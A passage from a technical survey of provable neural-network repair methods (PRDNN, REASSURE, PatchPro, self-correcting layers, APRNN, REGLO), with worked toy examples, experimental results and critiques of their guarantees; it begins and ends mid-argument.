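Fu and Li point out that decoupling doubles the number of weights. Tao and colleagues reply that only a naive implementation does this, because a better one can store the original network plus one extra layer. The network still takes longer to run, since later layers process two sets of values. In their test, 10,000 digit images took 0.35 seconds instead of 0.2.

Memory use during repair is a more serious problem for large networks. The linear program has a column for every weight in the layer and a row for every inequality, and each entry may be non-zero. When Tao and colleagues tried to repair ResNet152 (60 million weights) and VGG19 (144 million weights) on 50 photographs at a time, PRDNN ran out of memory. They had written their own version of PRDNN that could use a graphics processor, so the slow derivative calculations in the original code do not explain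 the failure.

### Jumps at the borders

Fu and Li's main objection is that decoupling can make the network discontinuous. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous because a neuron's output is zero at the moment it switches on. In a decoupled network, the activation neuron is zero at that moment, but its partner in the value channel may not be, so the network's output can jump.

The pointwise repair of the example network has such a jump at x = 1. Just to the left, h₃ is off and the output is close to −1.6. Just to the right, h₃ is on and the value channel adds 2.133 − 1 = 1.133, which brings the output to about −0.47. The original network's output approaches −1 from both sides.

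The proof of a region repair still holds, since PRDNN checks each border from both sides. But two almost identical inputs can now receive very different outputs. That may be tolerable in a classifier, whose answer changes abruptly at some point anyway, but it is bad for a controller that sets a steering angle. This network also cannot be globally robust with any limit below 1.133, however close together the two inputs must be.

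The objection does not apply to a PRDNN repair that changes only the final layer, if that layer has no activation function. The two channels then agree up to that layer, so the result is an ordinary network with new output weights. It has no jumps and needs no second channel. The ACAS Xu repair was of this kind.

Even with decoupling, a repair can change the output at inputs outside the specification. In the example, the specification covers only x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, but the repair also raises the output at x = 2 from −1 to about 0.07.

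## 2021–2022: adding a patch network for one region of inputs

To limit changes outside the specification, Fu and Li did not modify the original weights. Their tool, REASSURE, adds a small patch network that is active only in the linear region containing the faulty input and a thin strip around it.

*PRUNE* (2025) uses patches to make networks forget selected data. It treats patching as a third kind of repair, besides retraining and changing weights. It also describes another form of patching, which adds correction units after the image filters most sensitive to distortion and recovers some of the lost accuracy, while REASSURE's patches come with a proof.

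### From one faulty input to a region

REASSURE starts from a single faulty input and records which neurons are on. Within a linear region, the value entering each neuron is an affine function of the input, so the function's value and gradient at one point determine it throughout the region.

In the toy network, the faulty input (0.9, 0.9) gives z₁ = 1.7, and the gradient of z₁ is (1, 2), so z₁ = 1.7 + (x₁ − 0.9) + 2(x₂ − 0.9) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1. The same calculation gives z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂. Both neurons are on where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0. Within the unit square, this is the four-sided region with corners (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The output there is y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.

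This takes one gradient per neuron, regardless of the number of inputs. REASSURE does not have to list all the linear regions in an area, which is the step that limits PRDNN to two dimensions.

### The support network

The next step is to build a network that outputs 1 on the region and 0 a short distance outside it. REASSURE turns each inequality t ≥ 0 into a ramp:

s(t) = ReLU(γt + 1) − ReLU(γt).

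The ramp equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it fails by at least 1/γ, with a straight line in between. The number γ sets the steepness. For a region with m inequalities, the support network is

S(x) = ReLU(s(t₁) + … + s(tₘ) − m + 1).

Inside the region, all m ramps equal 1, so S = 1. If any inequality fails by 1/γ or more, the ramps add up to at most m − 1, so S = 0. With γ = 100, the toy network's S drops to 0 once z₁ or z₂ falls to −0.01.

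Now let p be an affine correction and K a number at least as large as |p| on the whole input set. The patch network is

h = ReLU(p + KS − K) − ReLU(−p + KS − K).

Where S = 1, this equals ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is p. Where S = 0, both terms are zero. The repaired network adds h to the original output and contains only ordinary ReLUs, so it is continuous, unlike many decoupled networks.

### The smallest correction

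REASSURE minimizes the largest absolute value of p on the region, subject to the specification. The network and p are both affine on the region, so it is enough to check the corners. The table shows the toy network's output at each corner before and after three possible patches. The output must be between 0 and 2.

| Corner | Original | p = −x₁/2 − x₂/2 | p = 0.25 − 1.25x₁ | p = −z₁/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
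| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Fu and Li's worked example gives −x₁/2 − x₂/2 as the answer, which is wrong. With this patch, the output is −0.3 at the corner (0.2, 0.4) and negative on about 2.6% of the region. The patch violates the method's own linear program, which requires p to be at least 0 at that corner. The error remains in the latest version of the paper, from July 2022.

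The patch 0.25 − 1.25x₁ satisfies the specification at all four corners. Its largest change to the output is 1, and no patch can have a smaller largest change, because the output at (1, 1) has to fall from 3 to 2.

The patch −z₁/2 has the same largest change, but its average change over the region is 0.40 instead of 0.61. REASSURE's objective does not distinguish between the two. Inside the region, −z₁/2 has the same effect as the l1 weight repair a = 0.5, but unlike that repair, it leaves the output at (0, 1) unchanged.

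### Avoiding the corners

A box around an image has too many corners to check, so Fu and Li use linear programming duality. To prove that an affine function stays below some limit on a region, they multiply the region's inequalities by nonnegative numbers and add them so that the sum gives the limit. By duality, suitable multipliers exist whenever the limit holds.

With the patch 0.25 − 1.25x₁, for example, the toy network's output on the region is 1.75x₁ + x₂ − 0.75. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, the output is at most 1.75 + 1 − 0.75 = 2. The output equals 0.75z₁ + 0.5z₂, so it cannot be negative where both neurons are on.

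In the dual form, the multipliers become extra variables in the linear program. Each limit needs one multiplier per inequality, so the program grows with the number of inequalities, not the number of corners.

### The theorems and the steepness condition

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE is sound. After the repair, every input in the linear region meets the specification, including faulty inputs that nobody had found. This holds for any γ, because S is exactly 1 on the region.

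REASSURE is also complete, meaning that it finds a patch for any faulty input. The original output is affine on the region, so an affine patch can replace it with any constant that the specification allows. In the toy network, p = 1 − y would set the output to 1 throughout the region, with a largest change of 2. Such a patch always exists, so the linear program always has a solution, and it usually finds one with a smaller largest change. PRDNN, by contrast, sometimes proves that the chosen layer cannot be repaired.

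Two further theorems require γ to be large enough. One limits the patch's side effects on other linear regions. Regions that do not touch the patched region keep exactly the same outputs. A region that touches it can change only in the strip along the border, and it still meets the specification if it did before. The correction fades out across this strip, and a large γ makes it fade faster than the original output can change.

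The other theorem is that the patch is minimal, meaning that no ReLU network that meets the specification and is affine on the region has a smaller maximum change. The theorem doesn't cover the average change, so both patches in the toy example are consistent with it.

Fu and Li show that a large enough γ exists but leave calculating one to future work, so a user cannot tell from the theorems whether a chosen value is large enough. The repaired network is continuous, but a large γ makes its output change abruptly in the strip. With the patch 0.25 − 1.25x₁ and γ = 100, the repaired toy network outputs 1 at (1, 0) and 1.98 at (0.99, 0), while the original outputs 2 and 1.98.

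### Several faulty regions

Each faulty region needs its own patch. Suppose the toy network's upper limit is 1.5 instead of 2. Then the region where only the second neuron is on is also faulty, because its output 2x₁ − x₂ reaches 2 at (1, 0). Patching the region where both neurons are on does not fix this, since the output at (0.95, 0) is still 1.9, above the limit.

Let p₁ = −(3x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2, which halves the output where both neurons are on, and let p₂ = −(2x₁ − x₂)/4, which reduces the output by a quarter where only the second is on. Each patch works on its own region, but (1, 0) lies on the border between the two regions, and applying both patches there would lower the output from 2 to 0.5.

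REASSURE avoids this double correction by patching in order. It applies p₁ to both regions, then adds p₂ − p₁ only on the second. At (1, 0) the corrections add up to p₂ = −0.5, so the output is 1.5. If γ is large enough, later patches do not undo earlier ones, because a repaired region counts as a correct neighbour.

The proof covers only the regions that REASSURE has patched. To prove a specification on a larger set of inputs, someone still has to find all the faulty regions or run a verifier on the repaired network.

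### Parameters and tiny regions

Every patch adds parameters and running time. In the HCAS collision-avoidance test, the average patch had 66 parameters, so patching all 87 faulty regions added about 5,700. An average of 66 is small, since 125 neurons give 125 inequalities, each with three coefficients and a constant. Most of those inequalities must have been redundant. A linear program can detect an inequality that the others imply, and the support network can then leave it out.

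Images are much harder to repair. Each inequality needs a coefficient for every pixel value, and the linear regions are tiny, so a patch may correct one image without correcting others that look the same. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured this on three classifiers of handwritten digits. They gave REASSURE 50 adversarial images to correct, then tested it on ten other adversarial versions of each original image, with each pixel changed by at most r. REASSURE corrected all 50 given images every time. The table shows the percentage of the other adversarial versions that it corrected.

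| Network | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected | 10.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Large fully connected | 8.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional | 47.2 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

A strong attack also found a new error near every repaired image. REASSURE did not change ordinary accuracy here, but it took 5 to 30 minutes to repair 50 images, and on the two larger networks it did not finish 500 within the 10,000-second limit.

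Their ACAS Xu results are harder to explain. After REASSURE patched 500 counterexamples to property 2, the networks' advisories changed on 85% of test inputs on average. Small patches should not have changed so many outputs. One possible cause is a low γ, which would have made the strips around the patched regions wide.

### Repair in feature space

For large image networks, Fu and Li treat the values at an intermediate layer, called features, as the inputs, and patch the linear region that contains the faulty image's features. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 input values, while later layers usually have far fewer, and fewer neurons remain to divide the feature space into regions. The patch for an ImageNet classifier still added about 500,000 parameters.

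The repair remains provable, because the network computes the faulty image's features exactly and the patch corrects every image whose features fall in the region. But the patch is now guaranteed to be local only in terms of features. An image that looks nothing like the faulty one can have similar features, so the patch may change the network's answer for it. For the same reason, the patch may also correct more images with the same fault.

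Fu (2024), in *Neural network editing*, lists large language models among the remaining challenges.

### One patch for each neighbourhood

Chi and colleagues built a tool, PatchPro, that repairs a network's behaviour on the whole neighbourhood of an image at once. The neighbourhood is a box containing every version of the image in which each pixel changes by at most r, and it may cross many linear regions. PatchPro gives each box its own patch network. An external indicator checks whether an input lies in the box and, if so, adds the patch's output to the original scores.

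PatchPro trains the patches much as the earlier tool ART trains a whole network, with a loss based on bounds for the entire box. It computes the bounds with DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation, and splits the box if the loss stays above zero. After 25 rounds it returns the patches it has, without a proof if any loss is still positive. Unlike REASSURE, which always finds a patch for its region, PatchPro is not guaranteed to succeed.

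On the digit networks, however, PatchPro succeeded every time, with up to 1,000 images and all three values of r. It took 13 to 19 seconds for 50 images. Each patch is a single layer that maps 784 pixels to ten scores and has 7,850 parameters, so 1,000 patches add nearly 8 million. PatchPro also repaired property 2 on all 35 ACAS Xu networks tested, in about 21 seconds each, using one patch the size of the original network. None of the advisories on the separate test inputs changed.

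A patch could satisfy the specification simply by adding a large constant to the correct class's score, because the specification requires one class throughout the box and the indicator already detects when an input is in the box. The indicator switches abruptly, so the output can jump at the edge of the box.

For CIFAR10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, PatchPro works in feature space and no longer provides a proof. REASSURE only needs the features of one image, but a proof for PatchPro would have to cover every feature value that images in the box can produce. PatchPro estimates these values by attacking the original network and recording the features of the altered images it finds, so it may miss some. The abstract nevertheless describes provable repair on "multiple high-dimensional datasets".

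Inputs outside the repaired boxes have no patch of their own, so PatchPro applies every patch made for images of the same predicted class. On CIFAR10, the repaired networks resisted attack on 93.4% and 88.3% of test images, the same as their accuracies on unaltered images. But PatchPro picks the patches from the prediction on the unaltered image and keeps them for every altered version, so the choice of patches reveals the class that the attacker is trying to change. In normal use, the system may receive only the altered image, misclassify it and choose the wrong patches. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest first detecting adversarial images with a separate method.

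### Layers that correct the output

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) adds a final layer to the network without analysing the rest of it. While the system runs, this layer checks each output against a list of rules and rearranges the scores if they break one. Each rule requires certain scores to be higher than others when the input meets some condition.

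Suppose the scores for five ACAS Xu advisories are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500. The first is for clear of conflict, and in this version the highest score wins. Clear of conflict has the lowest score, which breaks property 2. The layer corrects it as follows:

1. It picks a set of orderings that would satisfy the rule, here that the first score must be higher than the third.
2. It draws these orderings as arrows between the scores and checks that they do not form a cycle, which would make them contradictory.
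3. It ranks the scores to agree with the arrows, keeping the winner in first place if possible.
4. It hands out the original values in that order, which gives 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500.

The second advisory still wins, and "clear of conflict" is no longer last. Leino and colleagues prove that the output satisfies all the rules on every input where that is possible. Where the rules contradict each other, the layer gives no answer. For example, if one rule puts class A above class B for inputs up to 0.5 and another puts B above A from 0.5 upwards, the layer gives no answer at exactly 0.5.

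They also prove that the layer keeps the winning class whenever the rules allow it. The layer therefore cannot make a correct answer wrong unless the rules forbid that answer.

Rules may also contain "or", so this layer can choose between the two allowed advisories of property 8 separately for each input, whereas PRDNN required that choice in advance. The layer guarantees that the new advisory is allowed, but not that it is the better of the two.

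Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties fit this format. The layer made all 36 unsafe networks satisfy them without changing the winning advisory on any test input. This was a weak test of side effects, because none of the test inputs violated a property that would have required a different advisory.

The layer's running time does not depend on the size of the network. It added 0.26 milliseconds per input on ACAS Xu and 0.82 on ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 24 million parameters. With the layer, ResNet-50 took about six times as long per input. The rules for ResNet-50 required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same broad category of object, and the original network broke them on about 98% of inputs. Checking complicated combinations of rules is NP-complete in the worst case, but in tests with random rules, the number of classes affected the running time much more than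 the number of rules did.

Local robustness can also be written in this format. Leino and colleagues enforced it around 500 reference inputs on a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Before the repair, the network was robust around 328 of them. PatchPro gets the same guarantee by training a separate network for each neighbourhood.

The layer can only reorder scores, so it cannot keep a score within a fixed limit. It therefore cannot enforce the tenth ACAS Xu property or the toy network's requirement that its single output stay between 0 and 2.

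## 2023: repairing several layers without changing the architecture

PRDNN produces a network with two channels, and REASSURE adds patch networks to the original. Both changes make the repaired network harder to use, because compilers and specialised chips support a limited set of layers, most verifiers are designed for ordinary networks, and extra parts take memory and time. In one test by Tao and colleagues, patches for 500 linear regions enlarged a digit classifier from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and classifying a single image then took a minute and 8 GB of graphics memory.

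Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, changes only the values of existing weights and biases. The repaired network has the same layers and running time as the original, and existing verifiers can check it. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Zhe and Thakur, 2024) presents a repair method for a newer kind of image network that also keeps the architecture unchanged.

### Describing a region by its vertices

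The user gives APRNN each region as a list of vertices. The region consists of all weighted averages of those points, so two vertices give a line segment and three give a triangle. The specification also lists linear inequalities that the network's output must satisfy at every point in the region. A single input is a region with one vertex, so APRNN handles pointwise specifications too.

Correcting the output at the vertices is not enough, as a network with one input and two neurons shows:

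h₁ = ReLU(0.5x),  h₂ = ReLU(x − 2),  y = h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 0.5.

Tao and colleagues' version of this network has a third neuron, which is off for positive inputs. Suppose y must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. The original output rises from 0.25 at x = 1.5 to 0.5 at x = 2, where the second neuron turns on, and then stays at 0.5. Changing the weight of h₂ from −0.5 to −0.6 lowers the output at x = 3 to 0.4. The output is now within bounds at both ends of the interval, but it is still 0.5 at x = 2.

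### Forcing one activation pattern

PRDNN would split the interval at x = 2. APRNN instead changes the weights so that no neuron switches on or off inside the interval. It picks a reference point for the region, records which neurons are on there, and requires the same on/off pattern at every vertex of the region.

Take x = 3 as the reference point, where both neurons are on. Let the neurons' inputs be w₁x + b₁ and w₂x + b₂, and let c be the output bias. The pattern constraints are:

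1.5w₁ + b₁ ≥ 0,  3w₁ + b₁ ≥ 0,
1.5w₂ + b₂ ≥ 0,  3w₂ + b₂ ≥ 0.

A neuron's input at any point inside the interval is a weighted average of its inputs at the two ends. If both are nonnegative, so is everything between them, and the ReLU passes its input through unchanged on the whole interval. The network is therefore affine there:

y = (w₁x + b₁) − 0.5(w₂x + b₂) + c.

Checking the output at the two ends is then enough, as in PRDNN's region repairs, so two pairs of output constraints complete the linear program.

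The original network breaks one pattern constraint, because the second neuron's input at x = 1.5 is −0.5. The smallest l1 repair raises w₂ from 1 to 4/3. The output then falls from 0.25 to 0 across the interval, which also satisfies the output limits. With x = 1.5 as the reference point, the second neuron must stay off instead, and the smallest repair is twice as large:

| Pattern on the interval | Weight and bias changes | Total change | Output from x = 1.5 to 3 |
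|---|---|---|---|
| both neurons on | w₂ + 0.33 | 0.33 | falls from 0.25 to 0 |
| second neuron off | w₁ − 0.23, w₂ − 0.33, one bias + 0.10 | 0.67 | rises from 0 to 0.4 |
| not fixed | w₁ − 0.05 | 0.05 | rises from 0.175 to 0.4, then falls to 0.35 |

The last row is a valid repair, but APRNN cannot find it for this interval because the second neuron still switches at x = 2. Forcing a single pattern makes the problem linear, but here it also makes the necessary change almost seven times as large.

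### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, APRNN keeps the problem linear by changing only one layer's weights in each linear program, along with the biases of that layer and all later ones. Once the pattern is fixed, each later layer multiplies linear expressions by known weights and adds unknown biases, so its result is also linear. The program contains a pattern constraint for every neuron from the chosen layer onwards, at every vertex. Its objective combines the change in the parameters with the change in the output at the vertices.

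The layers before the chosen one must be affine on the region. If they are not, APRNN first solves further linear programs, working from the front of the network to the back. Each makes another group of layers affine without constraining the output, and the final program adds the specification as a constraint. The repair can therefore change the weights of several layers.

Tao and colleagues repair the example in two such steps. The first gives h₁ = ReLU(x/3) and h₂ = ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), so h₂ stays at 0 until x = 3 and the output rises from 0 to 0.5 across the interval. The second lowers the output layer's weight on h₁ from 1 to 0.6 and raises its bias from −0.5 to −0.2, so the output rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

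The proof for a deep network repeats the argument about averages layer by layer. The number of unknowns and inequalities in each linear program is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of vertices, so APRNN runs in polynomial time. It never lists the linear regions of the original network, so unlike PRDNN it is not limited to two dimensions.

The theorem guarantees that any network that APRNN returns meets the specification, but it assumes exact arithmetic. Wurm notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them. For example, a computer cannot store 4/3 exactly in binary, so the second neuron might still switch just inside the interval. Because the architecture is unchanged, the owner can at least run an ordinary verifier on the rounded network.

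### Which activation functions and layers qualify

The proof requires an activation function with at least one exactly linear piece, and each neuron's input must fall on the same linear piece at every vertex. ReLU has two linear pieces, which together cover all inputs. Hardswish, which some image networks for phones use, is 0 for inputs up to −3, equals its input from 3 upwards, and follows the curve z(z + 3)/6 in between. With Hardswish, APRNN has to move each neuron's input out of the curved part, even to repair a single image.

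This can make a network much less accurate on other inputs. Repairing 100 foggy digits took 5 seconds on a small Hardswish network but lowered its accuracy on clean digits by 25 percentage points. On a network with GELU, an activation function common in language models, accuracy fell by 42 points. GELU has no exactly linear piece and only approaches straight lines for large positive and negative inputs. Tao and colleagues prove the necessary conditions for ReLU and Hardswish, but not for GELU.

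The tool also supports convolutional, pooling and residual layers. Convolutions and residual connections are linear, so they add no conditions. Max pooling outputs its largest input, so the proof requires the same input to be the largest at every vertex.

### When the linear program has no solution

Suppose the example must also output at most 0.2 at x = 1.5 and at least 0.35 at x = 2. Lowering w₁ by 0.05 still works, because the outputs at 1.5, 2 and 3 become 0.175, 0.4 and 0.35. But if the network is affine on the interval, its output at 2 equals two thirds of its output at 1.5 plus one third of its output at 3, which is at most 0.27 and so below the required 0.35. APRNN would report failure with either reference point, although a very small repair exists.

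Splitting the interval at x = 2 solves the problem, since each half can then have its own pattern. Knowing where to split is much harder in higher dimensions, and every new piece adds vertices. A different choice of reference points may also help. PRDNN cannot repair the network for the three inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and APRNN finds a repair only if the reference points put the inputs in different linear regions. REASSURE does not detect the conflict between the three requirements and returns an incorrect network.

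Changing the rules for splitting and picking reference points is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Repairing a hidden layer is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method must miss some repairs unless P = NP.

APRNN can always repair a fully connected network for a single region with one set of output limits if the changes may be as large as necessary. It can set the chosen layer's weights to zero and use the biases to produce the required pattern and a constant, allowed output. Such a repair would be useless, but it shows that infeasibility comes from combining several requirements or limiting the changes.

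Ma and colleagues tested pointwise repairs of 50 backdoored images at a time. In two of their 24 main settings, APRNN's linear program had no solution, while PRDNN found a repair in both. APRNN must find weights that correct the answers and also preserve every neuron's state, which PRDNN's activation channel keeps fixed automatically.

### Speed and scale

Tao and colleagues first repaired 100 foggy digits on three classifiers.

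| Network | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 neurons wide | 5 s | 187 s | 490 s |
| 9 layers, 100 neurons wide | 92 s | 11 s | 1,503 s |
| 9 layers, 200 neurons wide | 372 s | 15 s | 15,356 s |

According to the paper's abstract, APRNN is more efficient than PRDNN, but on the two deeper networks PRDNN was 8 and 25 times faster. The times on the smallest network are hard to compare because PRDNN repaired the first layer, with 78,400 weights, while APRNN repaired the second, with 10,000. APRNN lost less accuracy than PRDNN on all three networks and corrected more of the other foggy digits. A lookup table of the 100 correct answers also met the specification, in less than a second, but corrected no other image.

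APRNN's advantage in scale is clearer on ImageNet, where PRDNN ran out of memory. APRNN took 49 minutes to correct ResNet152 on 50 commonly misclassified photographs and 61 minutes to correct VGG19, changing weights near the end of each network. For 50 foggy photographs, it took 44 and 32 minutes respectively.

These repairs need a lot of memory. In *APRNN*, the tool's documentation, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) specify 384 GB of memory and a 48 GB graphics card for the ImageNet experiment, and about 64 GB of memory for most of the others. They also warn that the solver may return a different repair on each run. The documentation lists accuracy losses of 3.15 points for ResNet152 and 1.86 for VGG19 on the commonly misclassified photographs, more than twice the 1.33 and 0.72 reported in the paper.

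To test region repair, Tao and colleagues took five foggy pictures of the digit 8, rotated each to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees, and used the seven versions of each picture as the vertices of a region. APRNN repaired all five regions in 59 seconds. PRDNN took 3,834 seconds to repair only two-dimensional slices of them, and REASSURE did not finish those slices within a day.

The repair was so fast because a region with seven vertices has at most six dimensions, even though the images have 784 pixels. Averaging a digit at 0 degrees with the same digit at 10 degrees gives a double exposure, not a digit at 5 degrees, so the proof covers these double exposures but not the rotations in between. In a test on the same five pictures rotated in steps of one degree, the repaired network was right 99.3% of the time.

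### ACAS Xu in five dimensions

The ACAS Xu network that violates property 8 must also satisfy properties 1 to 4. Tao and colleagues divided the inputs into small five-dimensional boxes and chose 24 that contained violations. In each box, the repaired network had to satisfy all five properties and give the same advisory at every point. APRNN took 56 seconds. PRDNN, which was given only 1,368 points sampled from the boxes, took 848 seconds, and its repaired network still violated the specification between those points.

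They then covered every input to which the five properties apply. They cut 230 larger boxes into 120 simplices each. These simplices are the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles and have six vertices. APRNN repaired the network on all 27,600 simplices in 102 seconds. This proved property 8 on its entire input box, which neither Goldberger and colleagues nor Sotoudeh and Thakur had done.

Tao and colleagues do not report how much of the network's other behaviour survived this second repair, but there is reason to expect substantial changes. The border where a first-layer neuron switches is a flat surface, and it cannot cut through any of the simplices. It must run along their shared faces or stay outside the covered area, so the repaired network has far fewer places to bend.

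Ma and colleagues had much less success using APRNN to repair property 2 on 36 ACAS Xu networks. They divided the input box into more than 500 pieces beforehand, but APRNN repaired only 8 networks, in 20 to 26 seconds each. They blame APRNN's requirement that each piece have a single pattern. However, one of the 28 failures was the network that Tao and colleagues had repaired for property 2 and four other properties. The two groups divided the inputs differently, and Ma and colleagues did not let any weight change by more than 5. Their result therefore shows that APRNN is sensitive to its settings, and some of the 28 networks may be repairable with different settings.

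### The cost of vertices

APRNN's running time is polynomial in the number of vertices, but a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ of them.

| Dimensions | Vertices of a box |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 65,536 |
| 784 | about 10²³⁶ |

Tao and colleagues measured the effect on the smallest digit classifier. They let d pixels of an image vary by up to 0.1 and required the correct class throughout the resulting box. With 16 pixels, the repair took 13,193 seconds (more than three and a half hours). In a second version, they divided the image into d patches and shifted all the pixels in a patch together. That version took 18,552 seconds with 14 patches and exceeded the 20,000-second limit with more.

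With 65,536 vertices, the linear program needs 6.5 million inequalities to fix the pattern of one layer of 100 neurons, and each inequality can contain a coefficient for every weight entering its neuron. Ma and colleagues measured a repair of a 16-dimensional region whose program had over a billion coefficients and took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve. Of 20 such repairs, one failed because the program had no solution and another because memory ran out.

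The limit on dimensions is lower for larger networks and when more regions are repaired at once. On a CIFAR10 classifier, APRNN repaired a single region in all 20 attempts when the region had seven dimensions, in 15 when it had nine and in none when it had ten. On the digit classifier, when repairing ten regions at once, it succeeded every time with up to 11 dimensions and never with 12 or more.

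Full robustness around a digit image, where all 784 pixels may vary, is therefore infeasible. Describing the same box takes only 1,568 inequalities, a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Tao and colleagues suggest working from such inequalities as future research. Ma and colleagues' tool, ProRepair, uses bound propagation to avoid listing vertices.

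## 2024–2026: repairing properties that compare pairs of inputs

The repairs described so far enforce specifications that apply to each output separately. A pairwise specification limits how far the outputs for two inputs may differ, so no single output can violate it. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented the first tool designed to provably repair networks that violate such specifications, after an early version appeared at a workshop in 2022.

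### Global robustness and individual fairness

REGLO works with a general form of global robustness. Let X be the region, Ω the set of allowed changes to an input, and ε the largest allowed change in the output. The network f must satisfy

‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X and every Δx in Ω.

If Ω contains all changes up to size δ, this is global robustness. If Ω contains only changes to sensitive features such as age or race, it is individual fairness: two people who differ only in those features must get nearly the same score. (The paper's formal definition holds the sensitive features fixed instead, but its experiment varies only age.)

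Ordinary training rarely produces a network that is provably fair in this sense. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) cites an earlier check of 25 classifiers in which the verifier proved none fair, found 19 unfair and reached no result on the other 6.

Limiting the difference between two scores does not guarantee equal decisions. If a positive score means approval, two loan applicants with scores of 0.004 and −0.004 satisfy a limit of 0.01, but only the first gets the loan. Requiring equal decisions for all neighbouring inputs would force the network to assign one class to the whole region, so *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) relaxes that requirement near the decision border.

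### Why single-input repairs do not carry over

PRDNN and APRNN require a specification of which outputs are allowed at each input. They could be adapted to a finite list of pairs, because if two outputs are linear in the weights, so is their difference. A whole region of pairs is much harder to handle because both inputs vary, which doubles the number of dimensions, and the two inputs may lie in different linear regions. For ACAS Xu, a box of pairs has 1,024 vertices, compared with 32 for a box of single inputs.

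Repairing single outputs can also create new violations of pairwise properties, because the output may change abruptly at the edge of a REASSURE patch or be discontinuous in one of PRDNN's decoupled networks.

### Every counterexample contains a steep point

REGLO avoids searching for pairs by looking for single points where the output changes quickly. Suppose f(x) and f(x + Δx) differ by more than ε. The straight line between the two inputs passes through finitely many linear regions, and the gradient is constant in each. The output cannot change by more than the length of the line times the steepest gradient along it:

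ε < ‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖ · max ‖∂f/∂x‖.

Some point on the line therefore has a gradient above ε/‖Δx‖. The diameter of Ω, dia(Ω), is the largest distance between any two changes in Ω. If Ω includes the zero change, ‖Δx‖ is at most dia(Ω), so the gradient at that point is above ε/dia(Ω). For fairness, only the gradient with respect to the sensitive features counts.

For a network with one input, ε = 0.2, and allowed shifts from −0.1 to 0.1, the set of shifts has diameter 0.2, so the threshold is 0.2/0.2 = 1. A line with slope 3 changes by 0.3 over a shift of 0.1, which violates the specification. A line with slope 1.5 changes by only 0.15, so it satisfies the specification even though its slope is above the threshold.

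The threshold is stricter than necessary here because the diameter includes shifts in both directions, but no single shift is longer than 0.1. Dividing by the longest shift would give a threshold of 2, which is exact for a straight line. A slope above 2 can still be harmless in a narrow region. For example, if the output rises with slope 3 over a distance of 0.02 and is flat on both sides, it changes by only 0.06.

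### The algorithm

REGLO uses this result to decide which linear regions to repair.

1. A mixed-integer program searches the activation patterns for the largest gradient. If it is above the threshold, REGLO records the linear region, excludes its pattern and searches again.
2. For each recorded region, REGLO bounds Δz, the difference between the last hidden layer's values at x and at x + Δx.
3. A convex program finds the smallest change Δθ to the last layer's weights θ such that ‖(θ + Δθ)Δz‖ ≤ ε for every Δz within the bounds.
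4. REGLO searches again, because the new weights may have made other regions steep. As in the counterexample loop, earlier regions stay on the list.

The last layer's biases cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, so only its weights matter. The program in step 3 is convex because the average of two valid weight changes is also valid, and any local minimum is therefore the global one. Under the l1 or l-infinity norm it reduces to a linear program. Changing an earlier layer would destroy convexity. (A later tool, ProGrad, places constraints on the gradients themselves.)

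The bounds in step 2 come from a twin network, two copies of the network side by side. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, show why it helps to link the copies at every neuron. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, and a shift may change each by up to 0.1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂),  y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

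If a program bounds each copy separately, it can only establish that both outputs lie between 0 and 1.5, so they might differ by 1.5. If it tracks the differences instead, each hidden value can change by at most 0.15, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The output can then change by at most 0.3, which is somewhat looser than the true maximum of 0.2. But the method is fast. Wang and colleagues certified networks with more than 5,000 neurons within five hours, while exact methods could not handle more than 64 neurons in a day.

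### Termination, and a gap in the proof

Changing the last layer does not move the borders between linear regions. There are finitely many regions, and every round adds at least one to the list, so the search must end. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the program has a maximum number of rounds. If it reaches that maximum before the search is complete, the guarantee for the whole of X does not apply.

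Fu and colleagues conclude that a network which completes the search meets the specification everywhere in X. Their proof overlooks pairs whose two ends lie on opposite sides of a repaired region, because each constraint covers only pairs with an end inside the region. Suppose again that shifts are at most 0.1 and ε is 0.2, and that the output is flat except on three adjacent pieces:

| Piece | Width | Slope | Rise |
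|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| middle | 0.02 | 8 | 0.16 |
| right | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

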